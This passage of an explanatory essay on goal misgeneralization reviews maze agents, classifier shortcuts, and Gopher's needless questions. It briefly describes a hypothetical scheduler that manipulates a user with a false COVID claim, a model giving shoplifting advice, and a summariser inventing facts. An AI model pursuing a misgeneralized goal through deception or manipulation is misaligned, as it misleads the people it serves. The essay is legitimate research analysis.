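Langosco himself later called the 2022 definition "flawed in many ways". One of his worries is that it describes every goal as a reward function over the states of the training environment. An agent that models a wider world might have a goal about things outside that environment. For example, a language model in a gridworld could be aiming to impress the people testing it, and a reward function over the gridworld's states can't express that goal. This probably doesn't matter for the CoinRun agent.

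A goal predicts behaviour only in combination with beliefs, as Dennett's description of the intentional stance shows. Tests on GPT-OSS-20B suggest that an observer can't always assume an agent knows where everything is, even on a small grid it can see in full. Researchers trained classifiers to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Such mistakes may come from a false belief about the grid rather than a different goal. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the model's moves as a whole fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, and altering the activations in single layers did not change its behaviour.

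Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because the prediction can also depend on the agent's beliefs. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments with the goal of making its patients healthy. Its estimates of how well each treatment works are exact for the patients it has seen, whose blood pressure varies for reasons that also affect the disease. It then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI could have either of two internal models of the disease, both consistent with everything observed so far. Under one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. So an observer who knows the AI's goal and has watched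 it treat every earlier patient still can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues also work out how much an observer can conclude about which treatment the AI will choose. The AI's preference for one treatment over another ranges from −1 to 1, and the observer can rule a treatment out only if the lowest possible value of the AI's preference for the alternative is above zero. In the example, the lowest possible value is −0.4 for the second treatment and −0.8 for the first, so the observer can't rule out either.

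The limits become looser if the AI has learned a proxy for health. If the proxy agrees with probability at least 0.9 when a patient is healthy, the two lowest possible values are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, both values are −1, and past behaviour gives no information about what the AI will do. The same happens when the AI knows that its environment has changed but the nature of the change is completely unspecified.

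These results assume only that a model of the world guides the AI's choices and that this model is accurate for the conditions the AI trained in. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits get tighter when the AI has an accurate model of several environments and the observer has data from all of them. Attributing a goal based on one kind of test, such as moved coins, is therefore risky, and an investigator who wants to rely on the attribution should vary something else as well.

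## What many trained agents do outside their training conditions

Most published cases of goal misgeneralization involve a few agents that failed in interesting ways. Attributing a goal to those agents may predict their behavior, but may not work for trained agents in general. To learn how often a simple goal describes what an agent does, researchers have to train many agents, test them all in unfamiliar situations, and count those that behave incoherently as well as those that behave coherently.

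### A choice between two objects

Brown and Young come closest to doing this. They trained agents in mazes on an 8-by-8 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. Each maze contained an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent saw the maze as an image, earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The object stayed the same throughout a stage of training, so one agent learned to reach red crosses and another to reach blue rings.

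The researchers first trained 12 agents on one object each. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more. They also trained agents with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298 agents.

Each test maze contained two objects. Adding the colour green and two new shapes gave 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

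Training on red crosses doesn't determine how an agent should choose between a blue cross and a green ring, so the choices could have been a jumble. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs. In the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted the more-chosen object in 89.73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

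The 89.73% figure leaves out near-ties, where the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points. An agent that always went to the nearer object would produce mostly near-ties, because the objects' positions are random. So the figure means that when agents had a clear preference, it usually fit a consistent ranking. It doesn't measure how often agents had a clear preference.

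The agents also didn't pursue most of the objects. On average, an object's score was below the score for reaching nothing. An episode that ends at neither object could come from an agent that is lost or from one that can navigate well but doesn't pursue either object, and both count the same in the scores. Measuring how often agents stay competent outside their training conditions would require separating these two cases.

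### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences using only a list of the objects it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

An object is described by a list φ of ten zeros and ones that gives its colour and shape. Its value to the agent is

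v = φ · S w

where S is a table of 55 adjustable numbers. S determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects its response to another. If the object is alone in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). The simulated training changes w step by step to increase

p + τ h(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy of the outcome. It is largest when p is one half, so the second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Without a worthless object in the maze, training moves w until the trained object's value is 1/τ. A second stage starts from the w that the first stage ended with. S, τ and a starting value for w make up 57 parameters, which all 298 agents share.

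The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so training pushes the trained object's value towards 1.43, at which the agent reaches the object about 81% of the time. If we assume that the simulated training runs to completion, the other fitted values imply that after training on red crosses alone, a blue cross has a value of about 0.57 and a red ring about −1.34. In a maze with both, the method predicts that the agent will go to the blue cross 58% of the time, the red ring 9% of the time and neither 33% of the time, so sharing the cross shape matters much more than sharing the colour.

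Brown and Young compared the method with several simpler or different versions. The loss in this table measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better.

| Version | Shared parameters | Loss on training histories left out of the fit | Loss on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 57 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
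| Ignores the order of the stages | 57 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for combinations of features | 67 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No feature affects another | 12 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 57 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The 57-parameter method has a loss of 0.151 on the full data. Fitting separate scores to every agent's actual choices gives a loss of 0.092, the lowest any set of scores could achieve, but requires 7,152 parameters. The 57-parameter method therefore achieves about 79% of the largest possible reduction in loss relative to blind guessing.

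An agent's behavior is noticeably harder to predict from its most recent objective alone than from all the objectives it trained on. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, and it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Another agent, trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, apparently because going to red things already worked when the second stage began. The order of the stages had a real effect but explained little of the overall variation, since predictions that ignore order are almost as accurate.

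### Which side the preferences help

Someone who defends describing agents in terms of goals can use the scores without changing them. An agent's 24 scores give a prediction for each of the 276 pairs, and the prediction is usually correct when the agent has a clear preference.

A sceptic can reply that similarity alone explains this behaviour. Training on an object makes the agent approach things that look like it, and the network's architecture affects which similarities matter. Brown and Young compare their method to the Rescorla-Wagner model, a psychological theory of how animals learn to associate a signal with something like food. A dog that has learned to salivate at one bell will probably salivate a little at a similar bell, and we can explain this without assuming the dog has a goal concerning bells.

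These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because similarity explains how the agents got their preferences, and those preferences predict where the agents go. But the study doesn't measure how much a goal adds over a description without one, because every version in the table except the last assigns values to objects. A fairer test would compare the goal description with a rule about the image, such as "move towards the largest patch of red", but this comparison doesn't include one.

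The study also can't give a rate of goal *mis*generalization. An agent trained on one object, such as a red cross, meets that object in only 23 of the 276 pairs. In the other 253 there is no right choice, because the designers never said what the agent should do when its object is absent. Brown and Young therefore call their subject "goal generalisation".

Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two stages of training. They found that shape generally matters more than colour, but this may not hold even in other mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow line, and it usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, changed some agents'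 preferences by changing only the seed. Brown and Young argue that having so many related training histories partly makes up for this. That is plausible for the averages but less so for any individual agent.

### Agents that pursue more than one thing

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found less orderly behavior in a simple environment where they could explicitly tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and which one an agent pursued was "often inexplicable". The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the goal, much as an explicit instruction would. This could well be true, but testing it requires identifying those features.

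Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese, each with a different size of region at the top right where the cheese could appear. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about the network whose region was five squares by five. The researchers collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the mouse came to a fork, with one path to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

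The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of trials, so "it wants the cheese", which is what the designers intended, describes this mouse better than "it wants the corner", the usual summary of this kind of experiment. Taking three distances into account raised the accuracy of the prediction to 82.4%: from the fork to the cheese in steps, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these increased.

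It is strange that straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, because the mouse sees the whole maze at once, and an agent that wanted the cheese as soon as possible would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visibly close to the cheese triggers the pursuit of it. A sceptic might say that the mouse has learned something like "head up and right, and turn towards cheese when it looks close". That rule would have worked well in training, where the cheese was always near the end of the route. Going to the corner and ignoring the cheese would often have earned nothing, because the cheese could be on any free square in that region. So for this mouse, the goal of reaching the corner never fitted the training data as well as the goal of reaching the cheese.

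The 82.4% figure leaves more than one choice in six unexplained. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier 2023 post on the same network, Turner and others in the group report that they had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and had dismissed runs that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither place, and in one it comes within three squares of the cheese and then leaves for the top right. They also couldn't explain one effect in their statistical model, which used four distances. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the corner, although they had expected the opposite.

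Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network, and those results are harder for the sceptic to explain. They identified eleven channels (grids of internal activations) about halfway through the network that track the cheese's position. When they replaced these channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the values came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. They could often send the mouse to a chosen place by raising one of 32,768 activations, although this worked less well far from the usual route to the top right.

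The mouse is quite different from the CoinRun agent, whose internal state showed no sign of the coin. The mouse's network represents where the cheese is and uses that information to decide where to go, yet in some mazes the mouse goes elsewhere. Failure to recognise the cheese in an unfamiliar place is therefore a poor explanation of many of its failures. But the evidence doesn't support a single stored goal either, since the network has at least eleven partly redundant cheese-seeking channels and shows signs of other such mechanisms that the researchers didn't find.

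The networks trained with the smallest regions, one and two squares across, didn't pursue cheese outside the top right at all. For most of the others, greater distances again tended to make the mouse less likely to go for the cheese.

### Between two goals in Monster Gridworld

An agent's behaviour can also fall between two goals without switching from one to the other. In a game that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld, only apples earn reward, but one agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. It did so less single-mindedly than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

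The researchers also trained agents on episodes longer than this agent's 25 steps, which gave them a good standard for comparison. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes behaved almost identically to each other. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

A goal that values a shield at, say, 0.6 of an apple may be a decent summary of this in-between behaviour, but it adds something only if the number helps predict what the agent does in a new layout, perhaps one with many shields and few apples. The comparison with the 200-step agent is more useful to an engineer because it shows which behaviour is excessive and that longer training episodes correct it.

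The agent created the unfamiliar conditions itself by destroying the monsters. A check on the starting positions alone would have found nothing unusual.

### How researchers chose the published examples

Shah and colleagues looked for examples that clearly fitted their definition. This is a sensible way to illustrate it, but it guarantees that the agent in every published example looks competent and purposeful, however rare such failures are.

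Shah later said, from memory, that two of the examples had taken no effort to elicit because they came from systems other people had built for other reasons. One was the agent that followed its misleading partner. The other was a language model that gave advice on shoplifting. The paper lists it only as a possible case, since the people who rated the model's answers in training may have preferred answers like that.

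Monster Gridworld took more work. The researchers set out to train an agent that would go on collecting shields for too long. At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead, so they made the monsters faster than the agent. The agent also moved rather aimlessly. Shah thought they had probably solved this by putting fewer apples and shields on the grid, which made planning a route worthwhile. They had also wanted shields in another gridworld, where the agent never stops learning, but couldn't get an agent to collect them, so they settled for a simpler version in which an agent cuts down trees faster than they can grow back.

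By making the monsters faster, the researchers removed a strategy that competed with the proxy. An agent that survives by running away is competent and has no reason to value shields, so it would probably have behaved well once the monsters were gone. Removing that strategy is legitimate in an experiment meant to show that a failure can happen, but it means the result provides almost no evidence about how often an ordinary designer would run into the failure.

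Many other attempts were left out of the paper. In one, the researchers guessed that a language model trained to summarise news articles might learn that stating facts about the real world is important, and so would invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but Shah's overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing the wrong goal. This supports the sceptic, because a distribution shift designed to reveal a misplaced goal produced muddled behaviour. It is also mildly reassuring about how the label is used, since the researchers had a goal ready to attribute and decided that the behaviour didn't justify it.

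We can't tell from the published examples how often goal misgeneralization happens without knowing how many attempts failed. Readers see the same five clear cases whether a team tried 20 ideas or 200 to get them. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were deliberately designed and so provide little information about how likely the failure is. They would like someone to take features that never vary in training, vary them at test time, and estimate what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization.

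Such a study would have to choose its features before seeing any results and report the muddled cases as well. Brown and Young do roughly this for colours and shapes, although most of their tests have no intended goal. The answer would also depend on how many training situations distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, as it did in the experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

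One reader took Shah's account to mean that competent misgeneralization happens only in odd circumstances and isn't the default. Shah agreed about the systems that existed in 2022 but not about future systems, because he expected them to be more general and more competent.

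## Classifiers and other systems that do not act

The CoinRun agent and the maze-solving mice move around, so it makes sense to ask where they are heading. Many machine learning systems don't move, including classifiers, which take in an image such as a photograph or an X-ray and return a label. Classifiers make plenty of out-of-distribution errors, and some of these resemble the missed coin, because the classifier relied on something that was only correlated with the right answer in training. The two 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization treat these errors differently.

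### Rulers, hospitals and snow

Shah and colleagues take the wider view. They write that errors of this kind in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization", and they assign each case an intended goal, a misgeneralized goal and a capability:

| Classifier | Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | Detect tumours | Detect rulers | Image feature detection |
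| Chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital | Image feature detection |
| Wolves and huskies | Detect wolves | Detect snow | Image feature detection |

The skin classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The X-ray classifier predicted pneumonia more often for images from hospitals with sicker patients. The people who trained the wolf classifier deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them, and the classifier learned to answer "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there wasn't, whatever the animal looked like.

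Machine learning researchers already called this shortcut learning. A shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the right answer in training for reasons that need not hold elsewhere. Ordinary image collections contain many of them. In ImageNet, a dataset widely used to train classifiers, most pictures of tench, a kind of fish, show a fisherman holding the fish (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*).

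*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a simplified network learns the shortcut faster than the intended feature early in training:

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the right label, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature. If the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the shortcut wins if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong. If it agrees only 75% of the time, it has to be more than twice as strong. The analysis treats the strengths as unknown, so an engineer can't use the formula to predict what a particular network will learn. But it explains the wolf classifier reasonably well without referring to goals, since snow fills much of the picture and always agreed with the label.

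The X-ray case may also fail the earlier check of whether a system that did the intended thing would have scored as well in training. If some hospitals have sicker patients, knowing the hospital helps a classifier guess correctly when the lungs are hard to read. A classifier that used the hospital would then have scored higher in training than one that looked only at the lungs.

### Why a label is hard to divide

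Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about classifiers. They write that goal misgeneralization can resemble the use of unreliable features in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that come with the right answers, and they call both "competent misgeneralization". But they think it is hard to tell a failure of capability from a failure of goal in supervised learning.

On one account, capability in reinforcement learning corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment responds to actions, and the goal corresponds roughly to the reward. The CoinRun agent learned what happens when it jumps at a ledge, but it learned the wrong goal. A classifier's label has no effect on the next picture, so the classifier has no such response to learn.

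When a network mislabels an adversarial image, it may have broken down, or it may have correctly picked up a pattern that people can't see but that predicted the label in training. An engineer can't tell which happened from the wrong label alone.

Shah and colleagues' table has a related weakness. For agents, it lists capabilities that a broken agent would visibly lack, such as dodging monsters and traversing an environment. But the capability it lists for a classifier, "image feature detection", is one that practically every image classifier has, including one that fails in a muddled way. Their written definition also requires that a little tuning would bring out the capability, which researchers have tested on classifiers many times.

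### What a little tuning brings out

The usual test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The classifier must label each bird a landbird or a waterbird. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and the rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 images. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the classifier does worst on, because a classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on a rare combination.

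Most of a neural network classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to score each label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, threw away the last layer and fitted a new one on a small set of examples in which the shortcut didn't predict the label. The rest of the network stayed exactly as it was. They did this for Waterbirds and three other datasets:

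| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | Words like "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

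The averages weight each group by how common it was in training, where the shortcut usually worked, so their fall isn't surprising. On the bird and hair tasks, the gain for the worst group is large for such a small change. The network must already have had features that distinguish the birds.

A different experiment showed this without any tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The first network had therefore learned to tell the birds apart, but a conflicting background often changed its answer.

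These bird networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have had useful features before training on Waterbirds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that the choice of pretraining strongly affects how good the features are. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on where an ability came from, but the source matters to anyone who wants to conclude that training on shortcut-ridden data teaches the right feature anyway.

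Izmailov and colleagues also compared ordinary training with a method designed to protect the worst group. On Waterbirds, ordinary training first scored 68.8% and the protective method 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, ordinary training scored 91.1% and the protective method 90%. The protective method had mostly changed how the network weighted its features, and the features themselves were no better.

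Later work complicates the evidence for a hidden ability. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining had sometimes seemed to help even when the extra data contained the same shortcut as the training data. They varied the ratio of rare to common combinations in both datasets, from 1 in 20 up to equal numbers. Retraining gave significant gains only when the extra data were better balanced than the training data. So retraining doesn't remove shortcuts by itself, but relies on the extra examples to supply information that training left out, namely which feature the designers want.

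Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, got some improvement without examples of that kind in the retraining data. They fitted new classifiers to the features of earlier layers, using only the ordinary Waterbirds training images. The best of these reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 79.4% for one fitted in the same way to the features that feed the last layer. They still used a separate set of images, from outside the training distribution, to choose the layer. So how capable a network seems depends partly on which layer's features the investigator uses for the new classifier.

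Medical images are closer to the ruler case. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin and no malignant case did. Among lesions without a patch, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant cases from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign cases from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the features the new last layer used responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the last layer's weights cannot separate the lesion from the patch within a single feature.

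It isn't clear that the patches caused the missed cancers. Le and colleagues also pasted patches onto malignant images. If the original classifier had treated a patch as a sign that a lesion was benign, it should have got most of these images wrong, but it scored 65%, about the same as without the patches. Only about 12% of its training images were malignant, while the retraining data had equal numbers of malignant and benign images. Retraining may simply have made the classifier more likely to answer "malignant", which would also explain why it did worse on benign lesions afterward. Anyone who uses quick tuning to test for a hidden ability has to rule out this sort of explanation.

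The ability can also be partial. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images in which the texture suggests one object and the shape another. A network trained on ImageNet classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34%, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. The first network is only somewhat "capable of classifying by shape", and the definition doesn't specify how much capability is enough.

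### How many classifiers pursue the shortcut

Shah and colleagues also look for another task on which the system scores close to the best possible. For a classifier that relies on backgrounds, the obvious candidate is labeling the background.

A classifier that labelled only the background would get every mismatched Waterbirds picture wrong. The ordinary network got about three quarters of its worst group right, and even the one that had never seen a mismatched picture got 38.4% right. Neither comes close to the best possible score at labelling backgrounds, because both also use the bird. The published descriptions of the skin and X-ray classifiers also show only a tendency to rely on such cues. A classifier that is *more likely* to answer "malignant" when it sees a ruler may still be rather poor at detecting rulers.

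The wolf classifier does seem to qualify. So do some networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group of test images. If the bottom half showed a coat or a dress, retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy on the clothes. That network meets every part of the definition, even without ImageNet pretraining.

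If the lower half showed a car or a truck, retraining did not recover the ability. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the car-and-truck network has a capability failure, although it had relied on the digit just as consistently. The difference matters to an engineer because a simple repair works for one network and not for the other. But it is a difference in what the networks have learned to recognise, and an engineer can describe it fully by listing which features are available and which of them the last layer uses.

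### The wolf classifier and its snow

Suppose one person thinks the wolf classifier seeks snow, and another thinks it uses snow as a feature. Both expect it to label a husky on a ski slope or an empty snowfield "wolf", and a wolf in a summer meadow "husky". Both also expect the label to change if someone paints out the snow behind a wolf. Because the two descriptions predict the same labels, the test that separated "wants the coin" from "goes right" cannot separate them.

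The comparison between agents and devices gives the same result. Let g be the weight an observer initially gives to the goal "answer 'wolf' for snow", and w the weight on the rule "if there is snow, answer 'wolf'". Both give the classifier's actual answer the same probability, q, on each photograph. If we ignore the other candidates, then after n photographs the comparison is

p_agt / p_dev = (g × qⁿ) / (w × qⁿ) = g / w

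After a million photographs, the observer favours the goal exactly as much as she did before she saw any. In a maze, naming a destination is shorter than listing the moves, but the classifier's goal and rule are the same length and contain the same information.

In less extreme cases than the wolf classifier, a description in terms of features predicts the network's behavior better than one in terms of a goal. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a Waterbirds network's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. In an invented example where positive scores mean "waterbird", a lake contributes 3 and a sparrow contributes −2, so the total is 1 and the network calls the sparrow a waterbird. If a muddier lake contributes only 1, the total is −1 and the network classifies the sparrow correctly, a change that the description "it is after water"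 doesn't predict.

"It detects snow" is much more informative than "it erred outside its training distribution", because it identifies the huskies that the classifier will get wrong. A defender of the wider view could cite this advantage, but people who study shortcuts were already naming the feature, and the word "goal" adds nothing to the name. The classifier also recognises snow in sunlight, in shadow and half melted, which the defender might say looks like pursuing one thing in varied conditions. But this is skill at recognising snow, which "uses snow as a feature" already includes.

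### Different means to one outcome

The snow example suggests that attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior only when the system can reach the same outcome by different means. The CoinRun agent can get to the right-hand end by many sequences of jumps, whereas a classifier can produce the label "wolf" only by outputting it. Dennett makes a similar point about a stockbroker, who can place the same order with many different finger movements.

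Nobody seems to have tested this line directly, so it is worth trying on some awkward cases.

A system can move without being an agent. The triangle that followed the walls of its grid moved all the time, but a rule about turning predicted its path better than any goal did. An agent can also contain a part that does not act. The CoinRun critic only estimates future reward, so "it overvalues the spot before the wall" fully describes its mistake, while the actor's behaviour may be directed at a destination.

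Having an effect on the world isn't enough either. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher payments push some of them into default, so the model's output may make its prediction come true. But the model does nothing different if a borrower manages to pay. If it had learned to cause defaults, we would expect it to try something else.

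Alice's flight assistant is a less clear case. It has a goal in a very literal sense, but it makes a single choice from a list using a weighted sum of features, as a classifier's last layer does. Someone who knows the three weights can predict every booking, and adding that the assistant *wants* expensive night flights doesn't improve the prediction. So a system can fairly be said to have a goal even when mentioning the goal adds no predictive value to a description of how it chooses.

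This would change if the assistant had more ways to bring about the outcomes its weights favour. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. When she later asks for a video call, it tells her how much she has missed the curry, then claims that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. Saying that the scheduler "is trying to get her into a restaurant" fits what it did in training as well as "it books restaurants" does, but also leads us to expect persuasion, which it had never needed before. The example is hypothetical, but it shows what evidence would justify saying that the scheduler is trying to do something.

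### Asking what 6 is

A language model produces many pieces of text in a row, so it can steer a conversation to the same outcome in different ways, even though predicting each piece resembles classification. Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on expressions like "x + y − 3". In the prompt, they described a computer that asks for any unknown values and then gives the answer. They followed this with ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns.

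Gopher then got new expressions with zero to three unknowns. Its questions were sensible when there were one or three, but with none it tended to respond with a question anyway. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the answer, 8. Shah and colleagues measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. They describe the misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering.

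The model did more than copy the format of its examples. Every example contained two questions, so copying would have produced two questions each time. But the results fit a short rule just as well, in which the model opens with a question and then keeps asking until nothing is unknown, and no test so far distinguishes this rule from the goal.

One way to distinguish the goal from the habit would be to have the user refuse to answer. A system trying to get a number out of the user might rephrase the question or ask for the other number. A system with only a habit of opening with a question would have no reason to persist. The result would depend on how the goal is worded, though. If the goal is only to have asked once, it is met even when the user refuses, and the goal and the habit again predict the same behavior. Under the proposed criterion, Gopher could therefore have shown a goal worth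 naming, since conversation offers different means to one outcome, but this experiment gave it no occasion to use them.

The Gopher example also suggests that the capability test is a little too easy to pass. Shah and colleagues count a change of prompt as quick tuning. In this experiment the prompt was also the training, because Gopher learned the task only from the ten examples and its weights never changed. Replacing one example with a sum that has no unknowns would therefore both improve the training set and count as quick tuning. Almost any failure that comes from a short list of examples will pass such a test if the model can do the task at all. Gopher mostly could, although it got some of the sums wrong.

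### Predictors that people use to make decisions

A classifier can become part of a system that acts. Suppose a wildlife agency puts the wolf classifier on a drone that flies around until the classifier reports a wolf. In summer the drone might climb towards the peaks, go around a storm and try another valley when the first has thawed. Knowing that the drone seeks snow is now useful, because it predicts where the drone will end up, even by routes nobody has listed. The classifier hasn't changed, so whether a goal adds anything depends on the whole system, and an engineer can't tell by examining only the network.

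Using a predictor to make decisions can also expose a fault that didn't matter before. Suppose a model learns to predict ice cream sales from what people are wearing and never sees the weather. On sunny days, 80% of people in shorts buy an ice cream, and on cloudy days 20% do. In the town that supplied the data, it is sunny 90% of the times somebody wears shorts, so the model learns that a person in shorts buys an ice cream 74% of the time (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). In a town where it is sunny only half the times somebody wears shorts, the correct figure is 50%. More data from the first town won't fix this, because the model's estimate was already right there.

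This is an ordinary out-of-distribution error. It becomes stranger when a shop owner uses the model to decide how to sell more ice cream, since the model may recommend handing out free shorts. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that a model is wrong about what causes what. Shorts predicted sales fairly well when people chose them because of the sun, but they stop predicting sales when the shop hands them out.

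If the system can also order the shorts, advertise them and find a new supplier when the old one runs out, we can predict its behaviour very well by assuming it is trying to get people into shorts. Under the proposed criterion, that is a goal worth naming. The case may also fit Shah and colleagues' definition, if a little tuning would get the system to sell ice cream properly. But the system might have the goal the owner intended and a false belief about how to achieve it.

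The owner could find out by handing out shorts at random for a few weeks and giving the system the results. A system pursuing sales should stop pursuing shorts once it learns from the trial that they don't help. If it understands the results and still pursues shorts, they have become its goal. Hill and colleagues found with images that extra data help when they break the link between the shortcut and the right answer. The trial would break that link, so it would also help repair the predictor, whereas watching more customers choose their own clothes would leave the link in place.

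## Whether known patterns of out-of-distribution error still hold

Errors on unfamiliar inputs follow some known patterns. For example, models that score better in training usually score better elsewhere, and a small amount of varied training data often prevents a failure. If goal misgeneralization is ordinary out-of-distribution error, these patterns should hold for it too. If they don't, engineers who rely on them will make mistakes, which would be a practical reason to use a separate name.

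### Better scores in training and better scores elsewhere

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of many models on new data from the training distribution with their accuracy on data from a different distribution. The two were strongly correlated on several standard image collections, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. The correlation held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. An engineer choosing between two models can therefore often pick the one that does better on data like its training data, even if she plans to use it on different data.

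The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a collection of tissue slides, and it can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have *lower* accuracy on shifted data if some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. Roughly, a model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to irrelevant features, which has little effect on its accuracy until those features change. Sanyal and colleagues also proved how much noise of this kind is enough to cause a large error after the shift for a simple linear classifier.

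Shortcuts can also break the pattern. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of their bird classifier, its average accuracy fell, but it became much better at classifying birds on unusual backgrounds. Someone choosing between the two versions by average accuracy would have picked the worse one for those birds.

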